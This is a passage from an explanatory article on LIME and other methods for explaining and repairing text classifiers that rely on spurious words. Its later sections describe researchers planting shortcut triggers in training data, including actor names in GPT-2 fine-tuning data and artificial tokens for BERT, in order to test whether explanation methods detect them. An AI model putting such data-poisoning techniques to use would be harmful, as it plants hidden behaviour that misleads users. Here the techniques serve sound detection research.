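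Snow is also an ideal cue for this kind of test because it fills much of the picture, everyone recognises it, and it clearly has nothing to do with an animal's species.

### Later studies with text classifiers

Later studies gave people harder tasks and usually included a control condition. Their results for LIME on text are much weaker.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, repeated the choice between a good and a bad classifier with two pairs of neural networks. For Amazon product reviews, they stopped training the worse network early, which gave it an F-score of 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the better one. For abstracts of scientific papers, they trained the worse network on narrow subfields such as quantum physics and tested it on all of physics, computer science and mathematics, where it scored 0.85, compared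 with 0.94 for the better one.

Participants saw one text at a time, with the three most important words for each network highlighted, and chose the more reasonable network. A confident answer scored 1 if correct and −1 if wrong, an unsure answer scored half as much, and "no preference" scored 0. LIME averaged −0.02 on the product reviews and 0.03 on the abstracts, so it gave essentially no help. Highlighting random words scored 0.02 and −0.11, respectively. The other methods also did poorly, scoring at most 0.12.

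The participants could often tell from LIME's words what the network had predicted, but not whether it was a good network. In another task, they saw only the three words and guessed which class the network had predicted. LIME scored about 0.7 on both collections, the best of nine methods.

The 2016 workers may have done so much better for several reasons. They saw six posts rather than one, and six words per classifier rather than three. Their bad classifier also used obviously irrelevant words, while an undertrained network may use roughly the right words but weigh them badly. The studies differ in too many ways to say which reason matters most, but Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's result is what we would expect if single explanations rarely reveal a bad classifier.

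In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict what a classifier will do. They recruited 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. In the text task, a neural network labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In another task, a classifier used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

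In one version of the test, participants studied 16 examples and predicted the classifier's output for new ones. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the prediction task. In the other version, they predicted how the output would change after an edit to the input. Half of the classifier's answers in the test were wrong, so participants couldn't succeed by guessing the true label.

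LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 percentage points on the income data and by 0.99 points (95% confidence interval ±9.58) on the film reviews. A gain of ten points on the reviews would still be compatible with the data, so this result doesn't prove that LIME is useless for text. Hase and Bansal also gave everyone a fixed set of examples rather than choosing them with a method like SP-LIME, and some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned.

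Participants nevertheless gave LIME's text explanations an average rating of 4.78 out of 7, the highest of the five methods. Across methods, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people did better on the examples whose explanations they rated highly. A user's feeling that an explanation makes sense is therefore poor evidence that they understand the classifier.

These results offer some support for using simulated users. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) repeated the prediction test with a program in place of the participants. After 16 training examples, LIME raised the program's accuracy from 82.3% to 94.2%. The human figures the paper gives for comparison, which match the income data, rose from 70.7% to 81.9%. The program was more accurate throughout, but it gained about as much from LIME as people did. It is unclear whether the same would hold for text,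 since LIME hardly improved people's accuracy there.

### Does a list of words for the whole classifier work better?

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), Arora, Pruthi and colleagues compared local explanations with a summary of the whole classifier. Their 173 participants worked with classifiers that separate genuine from fake hotel reviews. People classify only about 60% of such reviews correctly, whereas the BERT classifier got 89.8% right, so it must have used cues that people don't normally notice.

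Participants guessed the classifier's label for a review, then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence without changing the experience it described. They could see the effect of each edit immediately. Each participant had 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. The treatment groups saw explanations during training, and no one saw them during the test.

For one treatment, Arora and colleagues trained a linear "student" model to imitate BERT on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. It matched BERT's predictions on 88.2% of them. Some participants saw each review with words highlighted according to the student's weights. Others also saw a list of the student's 20 strongest words for each class. Integrated gradients, another local method in the comparison, adds up how sensitive the output is to each word along a path from an empty input to the real text.

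| Help during training | Correct guesses | Test reviews whose label changed | Average drop in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Student's weights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| Student's weights and word list | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

Nothing significantly improved the guesses. At editing, participants who had trained with LIME did slightly worse than those with no explanations, although the difference could be chance. Participants who had seen the word list did much better, changing the label of nearly a third of the test reviews.

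Participants paid attention to LIME. In 67% of cases, the first word they replaced in a review was among the 20% of words that LIME highlighted most strongly. But these edits lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to the words that the student or integrated gradients highlighted. Even a LIME explanation that is right about one review may not help much with the next, which contains different words. A list of words that matter across thousands of reviews is easier to reuse.

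These findings suggest that someone who wants to understand a whole classifier should look at a global summary as well as a set of local explanations. They don't directly contradict the 2016 result, because fooling a classifier requires much more knowledge than noticing that it uses "Posting".

More recent work hasn't settled how much highlighted words help. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), another study of a fake-review classifier, compares highlighted words with explanations written by a language model. All 166 participants saw both. The highlights come from a method other than LIME. The study also has no condition without explanations, so it can't show whether highlighting is better than no explanation.

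Anyone with a few thousand unlabelled posts could train a student model to imitate the newsgroup SVM and read off the student's strongest words. Unlike LIME, which uses altered copies of a post, the student would learn from complete posts, so it couldn't separate the effects of "NNTP", "Posting" and "Host".

Global summaries can also miss smaller problems. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey reports that FIND, a debugging method that uses only global explanations, worked better on significant faults, such as gender bias in detecting abusive language, than on less obvious ones, such as a shift between product types in reviews.

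### A summary tree from local explanations

Yang and colleagues combined local explanations into a summary of the newsgroup random forest. They wanted to know whether the odd words that Ribeiro and colleagues had found in a few posts mattered across the whole collection.

Like SP-LIME, their method starts with a matrix that holds every word's contribution to every prediction. It then looks for the word that best divides the posts into two groups. The strength of a split on a word is

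the word's average contribution in one group − its average contribution in the other

ignoring the sign. Suppose "Posting" contributes −0.15 on average in posts that contain it. In posts without it, the contribution is zero, so splitting on its presence has a strength of 0.15. The method makes the strongest split first and repeats the search within each group, which produces a tree. It then removes branches whose splits are weak on average, and uses posts that it had set aside to decide how large the final tree should be.

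"God" and "Christians" appeared only in the lower levels of the tree, below "Posting", "Rutgers" and "com", and most of the other words had little to do with atheism or Christianity. The forest, at least, relied on header words in other posts besides document 83.

SP-LIME's importance score adds up a word's weights, which favors common words, whereas the tree uses averages, so a word that occurs in 60 posts can rank above one that occurs in 600. But Yang and colleagues required at least 50 posts in every group, which limits how rare a word in the tree can be. "Keith" occurs in roughly 58 training posts, according to Ribeiro's figures. After the tree divides the posts by "Posting", each group may have fewer than 50 posts with "Keith", so the tree could omit the name even if the forest relies on it heavily.

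One advantage of a tree is that it can show that one word matters mainly when another is absent from the post. However, Yang and colleagues concede that they have no measure of how faithfully the tree represents the forest, and no confidence intervals for its splits. The hotel study, by contrast, reported 88.2% agreement for its student model. Any summary of LIME weights also has the weights' own faults, including the variation between runs that *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists among the method's limitations.

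Yang and colleagues concluded that the forest would not generalise to new articles. The tree alone can't establish that, because it shows which words the forest uses but not how its predictions change without them. A more direct measure is the rule from the first simulated experiment, which counts a prediction as untrustworthy if it changes when the suspect words are removed. One could delete the posting-host line and the other suspect words from all 717 test posts and count how many predicted labels change. If 200 did, about 28% of the forest's test predictions would depend on those words, including some that it gets right.

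## What can be done once a spurious word is found?

The simplest repair is to delete the spurious words from the training documents and retrain the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people who weren't machine learning experts could do this. They gave crowd workers the original newsgroup SVM, which had done little better than guessing on the web pages.

### Deleting words and retraining

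Ten workers each read LIME's explanations of ten posts, with ten words per explanation, and marked the words they thought the classifier shouldn't use. The researchers removed each worker's words from the training data and retrained the SVM, which gave ten new classifiers. Five new workers then marked words for each of these, which led to 50 retrained classifiers, and a third round led to 250. The workers judged the words only by their meaning and didn't know that the web pages existed.

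Average accuracy on the web pages rose after every round, and it rose more when SP-LIME chose the posts than when they were chosen at random. The paper shows the size of these gains only in a graph. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so three workers in sequence needed just under 11 minutes to produce a final classifier.

Along each path from a first-round worker to a final classifier, the workers deleted an average of 200 words with SP-LIME and 157 with random posts. Three rounds of ten explanations, with ten words each, can show at most 300 different words, so the SP-LIME workers deleted on average at least two thirds of the words they saw. They also largely agreed on which words to delete. Of the 200 words, 174 were chosen by at least half of the workers and 68 by all of them.

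A useful baseline for these classifiers would have been one trained after deleting every word in the explanations, without asking workers which to remove. The workers rejected most of the words anyway, so this might have worked almost as well.

### What deletion costs

Only some spurious words are safe to delete. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) compares directors' names in film reviews with negation words in natural language inference. Replacing "Spielberg" with another name doesn't change whether a review is positive. Negation words are a well-known shortcut to the label "contradiction", but without the word "not" it may be impossible to tell whether one sentence contradicts another. Removing information about necessary words like these from a model's internal representation significantly hurt its performance.

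"Posting" is like "Spielberg", because removing it doesn't change an atheist's argument. Identity terms in toxic comments, such as "gay" or "Chinese", are a harder case. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) trained a logistic regression classifier on TF-IDF vectors of comments containing such terms. They then replaced 17 identity terms with a single neutral token and retrained the classifier.

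Overall accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 89.0%, but it changed much more on comments containing "gay". It rose by 19 percentage points on the non-toxic ones and fell by 40 on the toxic ones, so the repaired classifier wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments but missed many more insults. Some of the drop in accuracy was desirable because the human labels were biased. For example, annotators had labelled "username is gay" as toxic.

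Deleting a spurious feature can hurt a model even when the feature adds no information. Khani and Liang show this with a linear model that has fewer training examples than features, so that many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. They assume that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose the correct score of a document is 2*a* + 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are genuine features, and a spurious feature *s* equals *a* + α*b* for some number α. The only training example has *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *s* = 1 and a score of 2.

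Without *s*, the model gives *a* a weight of 2 and *b* a weight of 0. With *s*, it gives *a* and *s* a weight of 1 each, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². Its prediction is then *a* + *s*, which equals 2*a* + α*b*. If α is between 0 and 4, this is closer to the correct score than 2*a*, so deleting *s* makes the model worse on documents where *b* is not zero. If α is outside that range, deleting *s* makes the model better on those documents. We can't tell which case applies from the training example, because *b* is zero in it.

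The newsgroup data also have far more distinct words than training posts. In one of Khani and Liang's image experiments, deleting the spurious feature lowered accuracy less as they added training data.

### Substitute cues

Removing one spurious word may make a classifier rely more heavily on another. In a second example from Khani and Liang, a model has two spurious features with weights of 2/3 each, and deleting one raises the weight of the other to 1.

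By the same calculation, deleting only "Posting" would reduce the header line's share of the score only slightly. Suppose a training post must get a score of 2 and has four features of equal value, namely "atheists", "NNTP", "Posting" and "Host". The smallest weights that fit are 0.5 each, so the header line supplies 75% of the score. Without "Posting", the other three words get weights of 0.67 each and the header line still supplies 67%, so deleting the whole line would make much more sense.

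The effect can be small in practice. Khani and Liang trained a network to predict from photographs whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, with earrings and hair colour as spurious features. When they set the earrings feature to whichever value was worse for each photograph, accuracy fell by 15.4 points when the network also used hair colour and 16.8 points when it did not.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

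Instead of deleting a word, one can train the classifier to rely on it less. Ross and colleagues do this by adding a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

*L* = −Σₙ Σₖ *y*ₙₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (*A*ₙⱼ × ∂/∂*x*ₙⱼ Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here *n* runs over documents, *k* over classes and *j* over words.

- The "right answers" term is the usual loss for classifiers. *y*ₙₖ is 1 if document *n* belongs to class *k* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*ₙₖ is the predicted probability. A document adds 0.11 if its correct class gets a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if it gets 0.5.
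- The "right reasons" term penalises reliance on the marked words. *A*ₙⱼ is 1 if someone has marked word *j* as irrelevant in document *n*, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the log probabilities change when the word's value *x*ₙⱼ changes slightly.
- The last term is a standard penalty on large network weights θᵢ.

If a logistic regression classifier gives a post a 0.9 probability of atheism and has a coefficient of 3 for "posting", the derivative is 3 × (1 − 2 × 0.9) = −2.4, and its square is 5.76. With a coefficient of 0.3 and the same probability, the square would be only 0.058. Training therefore shrinks the coefficient unless "posting" improves the right-answers term enough to offset the larger penalty.

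The penalty uses these derivatives, called input gradients, because training needs fresh explanations at every step and LIME is too slow for that. Ross and colleagues measured 2.59 seconds per newsgroup post for LIME and about half a millisecond for gradients. At those speeds, explaining all 1,079 training posts once would take 47 minutes with LIME and less than a second with gradients.

λ₁ sets the strength of the penalty. Engineers normally choose such a setting by its accuracy on held-out data, but held-out posts with the same headers would favour a classifier that uses them. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are roughly equal in size. Being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger λ₁ reduced the classifier to guessing. They prefer a penalty to deletion because people may mark the wrong words, and a penalised word can still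 contribute if it is useful enough.

Their text experiment used the same two newsgroups but didn't test this repair. They used the posts to compare gradients with LIME and to try a variant for cases where nobody knows which words are spurious. The variant trains a network, marks the inputs with the largest gradients, trains another that avoids them, and repeats. An expert can then choose among the networks. On the newsgroups, the most important words changed from one network to the next and mostly stayed plausible, but test accuracy was unstable.

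The evidence that the penalty works comes from other datasets in which researchers planted shortcuts. In one test, they added a grey square to a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Test accuracy was 55%, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary digits, and penalising reliance on the squares closed the gap. This is a strong result, but the researchers knew exactly which pixels to mark, whereas someone cleaning newsgroup posts must first find spurious words such as "Keith".

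### Turning corrections into training examples

A random forest has no gradients to penalise. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, propose a method called CAIPI that changes only the training data, so it works with any classifier. CAIPI builds on active learning, in which software chooses which documents would be most useful to label.

CAIPI repeatedly picks a document, predicts its label, and shows the user the prediction with a LIME explanation. If both look right, the user does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the user gives the correct label. If the prediction is right but the explanation includes irrelevant words, the user marks those words. The software then makes copies of the document with a marked word changed or randomised, gives them the same label, and adds them to the training data. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific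 reasons* (2020) gives the number of new examples as a fixed number of copies times the number of marked items, so three marked words with five copies each would produce 15 new documents.

This should help a linear SVM because an original post and its copy without "Posting" differ only in that word. If both lie exactly at the SVM's required distance from the boundary, they have the same score, so the weight of "Posting" must be zero. Posts further from the boundary do not force the weight to be zero.

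On clothing images with a similar planted shortcut, adding one altered copy of every training image raised a neural network's test accuracy from 48% to 82%. With more copies, accuracy passed the 85% that Ross and colleagues achieved with their penalty. The effect also depends on the type of classifier. On a small artificial problem, the copies had little effect on a standard SVM but clearly changed an SVM designed to use few features.

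CAIPI would probably work less well on "Posting". Suppose a user marked the word in all 231 atheist training posts that contain it, and the software added one copy of each without the word. Posts without "Posting" would be 55% Christian instead of 71%, so the word's absence would be weaker evidence that a post is Christian. But posts with "Posting" would still be 99% atheist. Removing that correlation requires more Christian posts that contain the word, and CAIPI would rarely create them, because LIME can't list a word that a post lacks. A developer could fix this by inserting the header line into Christian posts.

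Teso and Kersting tested CAIPI on the atheism and Christianity posts, using logistic regression and a simulated user. Corrections steadily improved the explanations. However, they had already removed headers and footers, and an automatic feature selection method chose the words that the simulated user treated as relevant, about a fifth of the total. Such a method may well select a name like "Keith" if it predicts the label, so the test doesn't show that CAIPI removes spurious words from this collection.

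### Tools for correcting neural networks

In FIND, the debugging method from Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, people judge what a network has learned instead of individual predictions. Their text classifiers had 30 internal features, each responding to certain sequences of two to four words. FIND shows each feature's sequences as a word cloud, and ten crowd workers say which class it fits, if any. If the majority answer doesn't match the class the feature supports in the network, FIND disables the feature. It then retrains only the final layer, which turns the remaining features into a prediction.

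On the atheism and Christianity posts, FIND disabled an average of 14.33 of the 30 features based on the workers' answers. Each score below is the average of the two classes' F-scores.

| Test data | Before FIND | After FIND |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Web pages about religion | 0.731 | 0.799 |

As with the hand-cleaned SVM, the loss on newsgroup posts was small and the gain on web pages was larger. Many of the prominent atheism words in the original networks were names, including "Keith", "Gregg" and "Schneider". FIND is some of the most direct evidence that people can fix this problem without choosing words one at a time.

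The same procedure made an abusive-language classifier more biased against texts about women, after FIND disabled 12 features based on the workers' answers. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible", and the workers reasonably judged them relevant. When one annotator instead disabled every feature that involved gender words, 18 on average, the bias fell but the F-score dropped by 4%. Disabling a feature that mixes good and bad evidence removes both. The procedure also takes far more work on larger networks such as BERT, which has 768 features.

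*XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) lets users correct how a model uses individual words by clicking on them. One view shows a single document with its important words highlighted, and another ranks words by their average importance across all documents. The user marks a word to remove or add, and XMD retrains the model with an extra term in the loss. The term measures the distance between the word's importance score and a target of 0 for a removed word or 1 for an added word. A loss of this general form is the dominant way to train models on highlighted words, according to *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022).

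With XMD, the accuracy of a sentiment classifier trained on short film reviews rose from 82.0% to 94.5% on a different collection of film reviews. On product reviews, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 88.4% when XMD measured the distance to the target with squared differences, but rose to 92.3% with absolute differences. For hate speech, the researchers set XMD to ignore words such as "black" and "muslims". Results on three outside collections were mixed, and on one of them accuracy went from 64.5% to between 59.3% and 67.9%, depending on the settings.

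These experiments used existing annotations and word lists instead of live users, so they show how well XMD can work with good feedback but don't test how good users' feedback would be. Two graduate students timed the annotation and found that correcting a highlighted document took about 60 seconds, compared with 110 seconds for marking the important words from scratch.

It is hard to say which of these methods is best. Hartmann and Sonntag found almost no studies comparing different ways of learning from human explanations, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found none that tested which debugging technique suits which task or model.

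### Rebalancing the data

A developer can also weaken a shortcut by changing how often the cue appears with each label. The usual approach groups the training data by label and by whether the cue is present, then samples the same number of examples from each group. "Posting" appears in 231 atheist posts and 2 Christian posts, and is absent from 249 atheist posts and 597 Christian posts. The smallest group has two posts, so a balanced training set would have only eight. For a cue this strong, the developer would have to create more Christian posts that contain the cue or give the two existing ones very large weights.

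Rebalancing is more practical when the collection is large and the cue is weaker. Ravuru and Srivastava edited texts to confirm which patterns a classifier used, then built balanced groups from those patterns and compared several ways of retraining. One of their collections, CivilComments, has about 269,000 training examples.

Their main measure on CivilComments is worst-group accuracy. They divided the test comments into 16 groups, by label and by which of eight identities a comment mentions, and reported the classifier's accuracy on the group where it was lowest. For NLI they used HANS, a test set on which shortcuts such as word overlap fail.

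| Training method | Toxic comments, worst group, BERT | Toxic comments, worst group, RoBERTa | HANS, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.0% | 55.7% | 52.4% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 71.8% | 72.1% | no clear gain |
| Product of experts | 66.0% | 64.9% | 63.8% |
| Weighted product of experts | 64.7% | 61.8% | 65.0% |

Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the network's final layer on the balanced groups. It was the best method for toxic comments, and it lowered BERT's average accuracy only from 92.6% to 91.0%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% accuracy on the worst group using groups based on human labels, and groups based on patterns found by software did at least as well.

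On NLI, the same method was no better than standard training. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to retraining only the final layer, which can't reweight syntactic patterns that are spread across the three labels. The product of experts worked better. It adds a small model whose only input is whether the suspect patterns are present, and combines the two models' outputs during training. The main model then gains little from learning those patterns itself. The weighted version also adjusts for how common each combination of pattern and label is. Its score on HANS varied by more than four points between training runs, so its lead over the plain version is weak evidence that it works better.

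Choosing the patterns carefully also helped. Deep Feature Reweighting reached only 64.8% for BERT's worst group when the patterns were the ten words most associated with a label. All ten were insults, and none named an identity group.

Even perfect balance doesn't guarantee that a classifier will ignore the cue. Khani and Liang give an example with two training documents that have different labels and both contain the cue, so the cue can't help tell them apart. The model with the smallest weights still gives the cue a weight of 1/3, because this allows smaller weights on the other features. That weight can cause errors on new documents.

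### Checking the repair

Accuracy on ordinary test data can drop whether a repair succeeds or fails. A classifier that loses a shortcut should do worse on data where the shortcut works, but deleting useful words also lowers accuracy.

The developer should first explain the retrained classifier again, preferably on documents newly chosen by SP-LIME, because the old selection covers the words that the old classifier used. The new explanations can reveal substitute cues, such as "Host" after the developer deletes "Posting", which is why the crowd experiment had three rounds. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni warn of "local decision pitfalls", where fixes that each improve one prediction together make the classifier worse, so it is sensible to measure overall performance after every round.

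After training with an explanation penalty, new explanations are weaker evidence that the network no longer relies on the spurious word, because the training aimed to make the explanations look right. A network trained to have small gradients for "posting" may still change its prediction when someone removes the whole header line. The developer should therefore check the network with a different explanation method and also by editing some documents directly.

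Data from another source give a better test of whether the classifier has become more useful. The web pages served this purpose for both the hand-cleaned SVM and FIND. But if a developer tries 20 repairs and keeps the one that scores highest on the web pages, that score will be too optimistic, so half of the pages should stay unused until the choice is final.

Finally, the developer should measure accuracy on posts where the cue and the label disagree. For "Posting", these are mainly the 179 or so atheist test posts without the word. If the repaired classifier is still much less accurate on these than on the atheist posts with the word, it may still depend on the header, although the two sets of posts could differ in other ways.

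Khani and Liang's robust accuracy avoids that problem by comparing each document with altered versions of itself. A prediction counts as correct only if it stays correct for every value of the spurious feature. Their original toxicity classifier was 90.1% accurate on ordinary comments but only 74.9% accurate by this measure. For the newsgroups, one could classify all 717 test posts with and without a posting-host line and count a post as correct only if both answers are right. A classifier that scored 88% on the ordinary test and 87% on this one would depend little on the line, while one that scored 94% and 70% would still need repair.

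## How reliably does LIME point to the words a classifier uses?

A developer who deletes the words LIME highlights is relying on LIME to have found the words the classifier uses. This is hard to check on the newsgroup SVM because nobody has an independent list of those words. Researchers therefore test LIME on classifiers whose important words they already know, either because the classifier is simple enough to inspect directly or because they planted a shortcut in its training data.

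### Transparent classifiers

Mardaoui and Garreau argue that, at a minimum, if a model depends on the presence of one word, its explanation should give that word a high weight. LIME did this in their small examples. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues had tested LIME on models closer to real classifiers. They trained decision trees and sparse logistic regression, in which most words have a coefficient of zero, on book and DVD reviews. They restricted both so that no more than ten words affected the prediction for any one review, then counted how many of those words appeared in LIME's ten-word explanation.

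LIME found more than 90% of the words each classifier used, on average, for both classifiers and both sets of reviews. The greedy method, which removes one word at a time, did much worse on the decision trees, where removing a single word often changes nothing. LIME avoids this problem by removing many words at once.

The 90% figure is recall, the share of the important words that LIME found. It doesn't account for irrelevant words in the explanation. If only four words in a review matter, a ten-word explanation that lists those four and six irrelevant ones has 100% recall. The test also used 15,000 copies of each review, three times the package's default, and its classifiers were far simpler than a neural network.

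### Planted shortcuts

Explanation methods can disagree badly about the same prediction by a neural network. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which one method gives the word "eastwood" the highest score and LIME gives it the lowest. A developer who suspects that the network has learned to favour certain actors can't tell from these scores which method to believe.

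So they planted shortcuts. They took three collections of labelled texts (the SST-2 and IMDB film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not) and added 20% more examples. Each new example was an existing text with artificial tokens inserted at random positions and a label that depended only on those tokens. There were three kinds of rule:

- Single token. Each label has its own token, and the token's presence decides the label.
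- Token in context. The label's token counts only if a second, neutral token is also in the text.
- Ordered pair. Two tokens are both present, and their order decides the label.

For the two-token rules, they also inserted single tokens into ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that the network would have to learn the combination.

The researchers trained two kinds of network, BERT and an LSTM, an older design that reads a text word by word. Before testing any explanations, they checked that the networks had learned the rules. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, every network trained on the altered data was at least 99.7% accurate. Networks trained on the original data got 50%, so nothing else in those texts indicated the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts barely changed, so a normal test score would not have revealed the shortcut.

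They measured precision at the top of each explanation. For a single planted token, precision is the share of texts in which that token ranks first. For the two-token rules, it is the share of planted tokens ranked in the top two, so a method that always finds one of the two scores 0.5. The table compares LIME, using 3,000 copies of each text, with the gradient norm. A neural network represents each token as a list of numbers, and the gradient norm measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in that list.

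| Texts | Rule | LIME, BERT | Gradient norm, BERT | LIME, LSTM | Gradient norm, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Single token | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| SST-2 | Token in context | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| SST-2 | Ordered pair | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| IMDB | Single token | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IMDB | Token in context | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| IMDB | Ordered pair | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
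| Wikipedia comments | Single token | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Wikipedia comments | Token in context | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia comments | Ordered pair | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

When a single token decided the label, LIME almost never missed it, but it was much less reliable when the rule needed two. The lowest figure, 0.59, means that LIME ranked both tokens in the top two places in only 18% of the comments, assuming it always ranked at least one of them there. The other token was often far down the list. On average, a reader would have had to read 77 words of the list to see both, and LIME's default explanation has ten.

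It isn't clear why the second token ranks so low. A rule that needs both tokens should give them similar weights, as it did in the earlier example with "NNTP" and "Posting". But Bastings and colleagues verified the rules on complete texts, while LIME's copies are missing many words, and a network may respond to one token alone in such copies. If so, LIME's weights could correctly describe the network's behaviour on the copies and still score low.

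An explanation that shows only one of a rule's two words is still useful for finding spurious words. A developer who sees only "Posting" will look at the header and find the rest of the line. The explanation is less useful for understanding the rule, because it doesn't show that the rule uses a second word.

Averaged over the nine rows, the gradient norm scores 0.98 on BERT and 0.61 on the LSTM, while LIME scores 0.83 and 0.85. Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm for BERT, and these figures clearly support that. But someone with an unfamiliar network wouldn't know in advance whether the gradient norm would work as well on it, and someone without access to the network's internals couldn't calculate gradients. Gradient scores also depend heavily on small choices. Averaging the same numbers instead of taking their norm cut the scores on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46.

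All these figures come from one training run per network. The planted tokens were also unusually easy for LIME to find, because they occurred nowhere else and predicted the label perfectly. "Posting", by contrast, is missing from more than half of the atheist training posts, and the newsgroup classifiers combine it with many weaker cues.

### How many copies, and how to remove a word

Bastings and colleagues also varied the number of copies LIME makes. With 100 copies instead of 3,000, the score for BERT on the ordered pairs in IMDB fell from 0.71 to 0.44, and the score for single tokens in the Wikipedia comments fell from 1.00 to 0.67. Going from 1,000 copies to 3,000 made little difference. The LIME package makes 5,000 copies by default, but Interpreto, a newer Python library that includes LIME, makes only 100 unless the user asks for more.

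The scores also depended on how LIME removed words. It can delete a word or replace it with a placeholder. BERT has two suitable placeholders. One stands for words outside its vocabulary, and the other, the mask token, marks a gap for BERT to fill. The average scores over the nine tests, with 3,000 copies, are as follows.

| Removal method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-word placeholder | 0.83 | 0.85 |
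| Mask token | 0.78 | not applicable |
| Deletion | 0.76 | 0.85 |

Bastings and colleagues suggest that the unknown-word placeholder works best because it appeared in BERT's training on the classification task, whereas the mask token appeared only in its earlier, general training. This plausibly explains the gap between the two placeholders, but not why deletion did worse than the unknown-word placeholder on BERT and just as well on the LSTM, since that placeholder appeared in both networks' training. The package deletes words from text by default, so users of BERT-like classifiers should probably switch to a placeholder.

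### Actor names in film reviews

More recently, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) tested a planted shortcut in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that works by predicting the next word, as current chatbots do. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, they fine-tuned it to answer "A" for a negative film review and "B" for a positive one. They planted the names of arbitrarily chosen real actors rather than artificial tokens. In one version, Morgan Freeman appeared only in positive reviews and Adam Sandler only in negative ones.

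When the names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, putting the "bad" actor into positive reviews cut the model's accuracy on them from 84% to 54%, and putting the "good" actor into negative reviews cut it from 70% to 33%. When the names appeared in 1%, the model misclassified nearly every review altered this way. The names are a more realistic shortcut than the artificial tokens, since the model still used the rest of the review.

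One test of LIME used 1,000 positive reviews and inserted either the "bad" actor's name (the shortcut) or a random, ordinary name that the model had no reason to use. A good method should give the actor's name a higher score than the random name. The test measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen shortcut name scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

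By this measure, LIME did about as well as head-based token attribution, a new method that Eshuijs and colleagues designed for the purpose, and both beat integrated gradients. The new method finds the network components that push the answer towards one label and traces their signal back to particular tokens. It left a wider gap between the scores of the two kinds of name, relative to their spread, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off when nobody knows which names are suspicious. It also needs only one run of the model, compared with 1,000 to 3,000 for LIME (the paper gives both figures).

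They then looked at reviews without planted names. One ends with "Rating: 4/10", and numerical ratings are a known shortcut in this collection. The new method gave "10" by far the highest score, while LIME scored "vampire" highest and gave the rating very little weight. LIME may have missed a real shortcut, but nobody edited the rating to see whether the prediction changed. This is therefore weaker evidence than the test with actors' names, where the right answer was known.

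### Variation between runs

LIME tests a classifier on copies of a document with words deleted at random, so two runs on the same document can give different explanations. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues described the method as fairly robust to this noise, but later researchers have mostly disagreed. *Green LIME* (2025), which proposes choosing the altered copies systematically, calls instability the most frequent criticism of LIME. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes LIME as popular despite its instability.

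Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, measured how much LIME's explanations of newsgroup posts vary between runs. They trained naive Bayes classifiers on two pairs of groups, ran LIME 100 times on each of a few posts, and counted how often each word appeared in the explanations. For one post from the electronics and cryptography pair, the same three words, "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom", appeared in all 100 explanations. For the atheism and Christianity pair, where each explanation had six words, the words varied from run to run, and many of the frequent ones had nothing to do with religion.

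Zhang and colleagues considered the cryptography explanation credible because they found its words consistent and relevant. Only "crypto" is clearly relevant. "Sternlight" looks like a surname, and Netcom was an internet provider, so these two words are probably the same kind of cue as "Keith" and "caltech". A stable explanation is good evidence that the classifier uses the words, but not that it should use them.

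A rough calculation shows which words are likely to change. A LIME weight is more or less the difference between two averages, one over the copies with the word and one over the copies without it. If each average covers half of *n* copies, the random error in the difference is about

2*s* / √*n*

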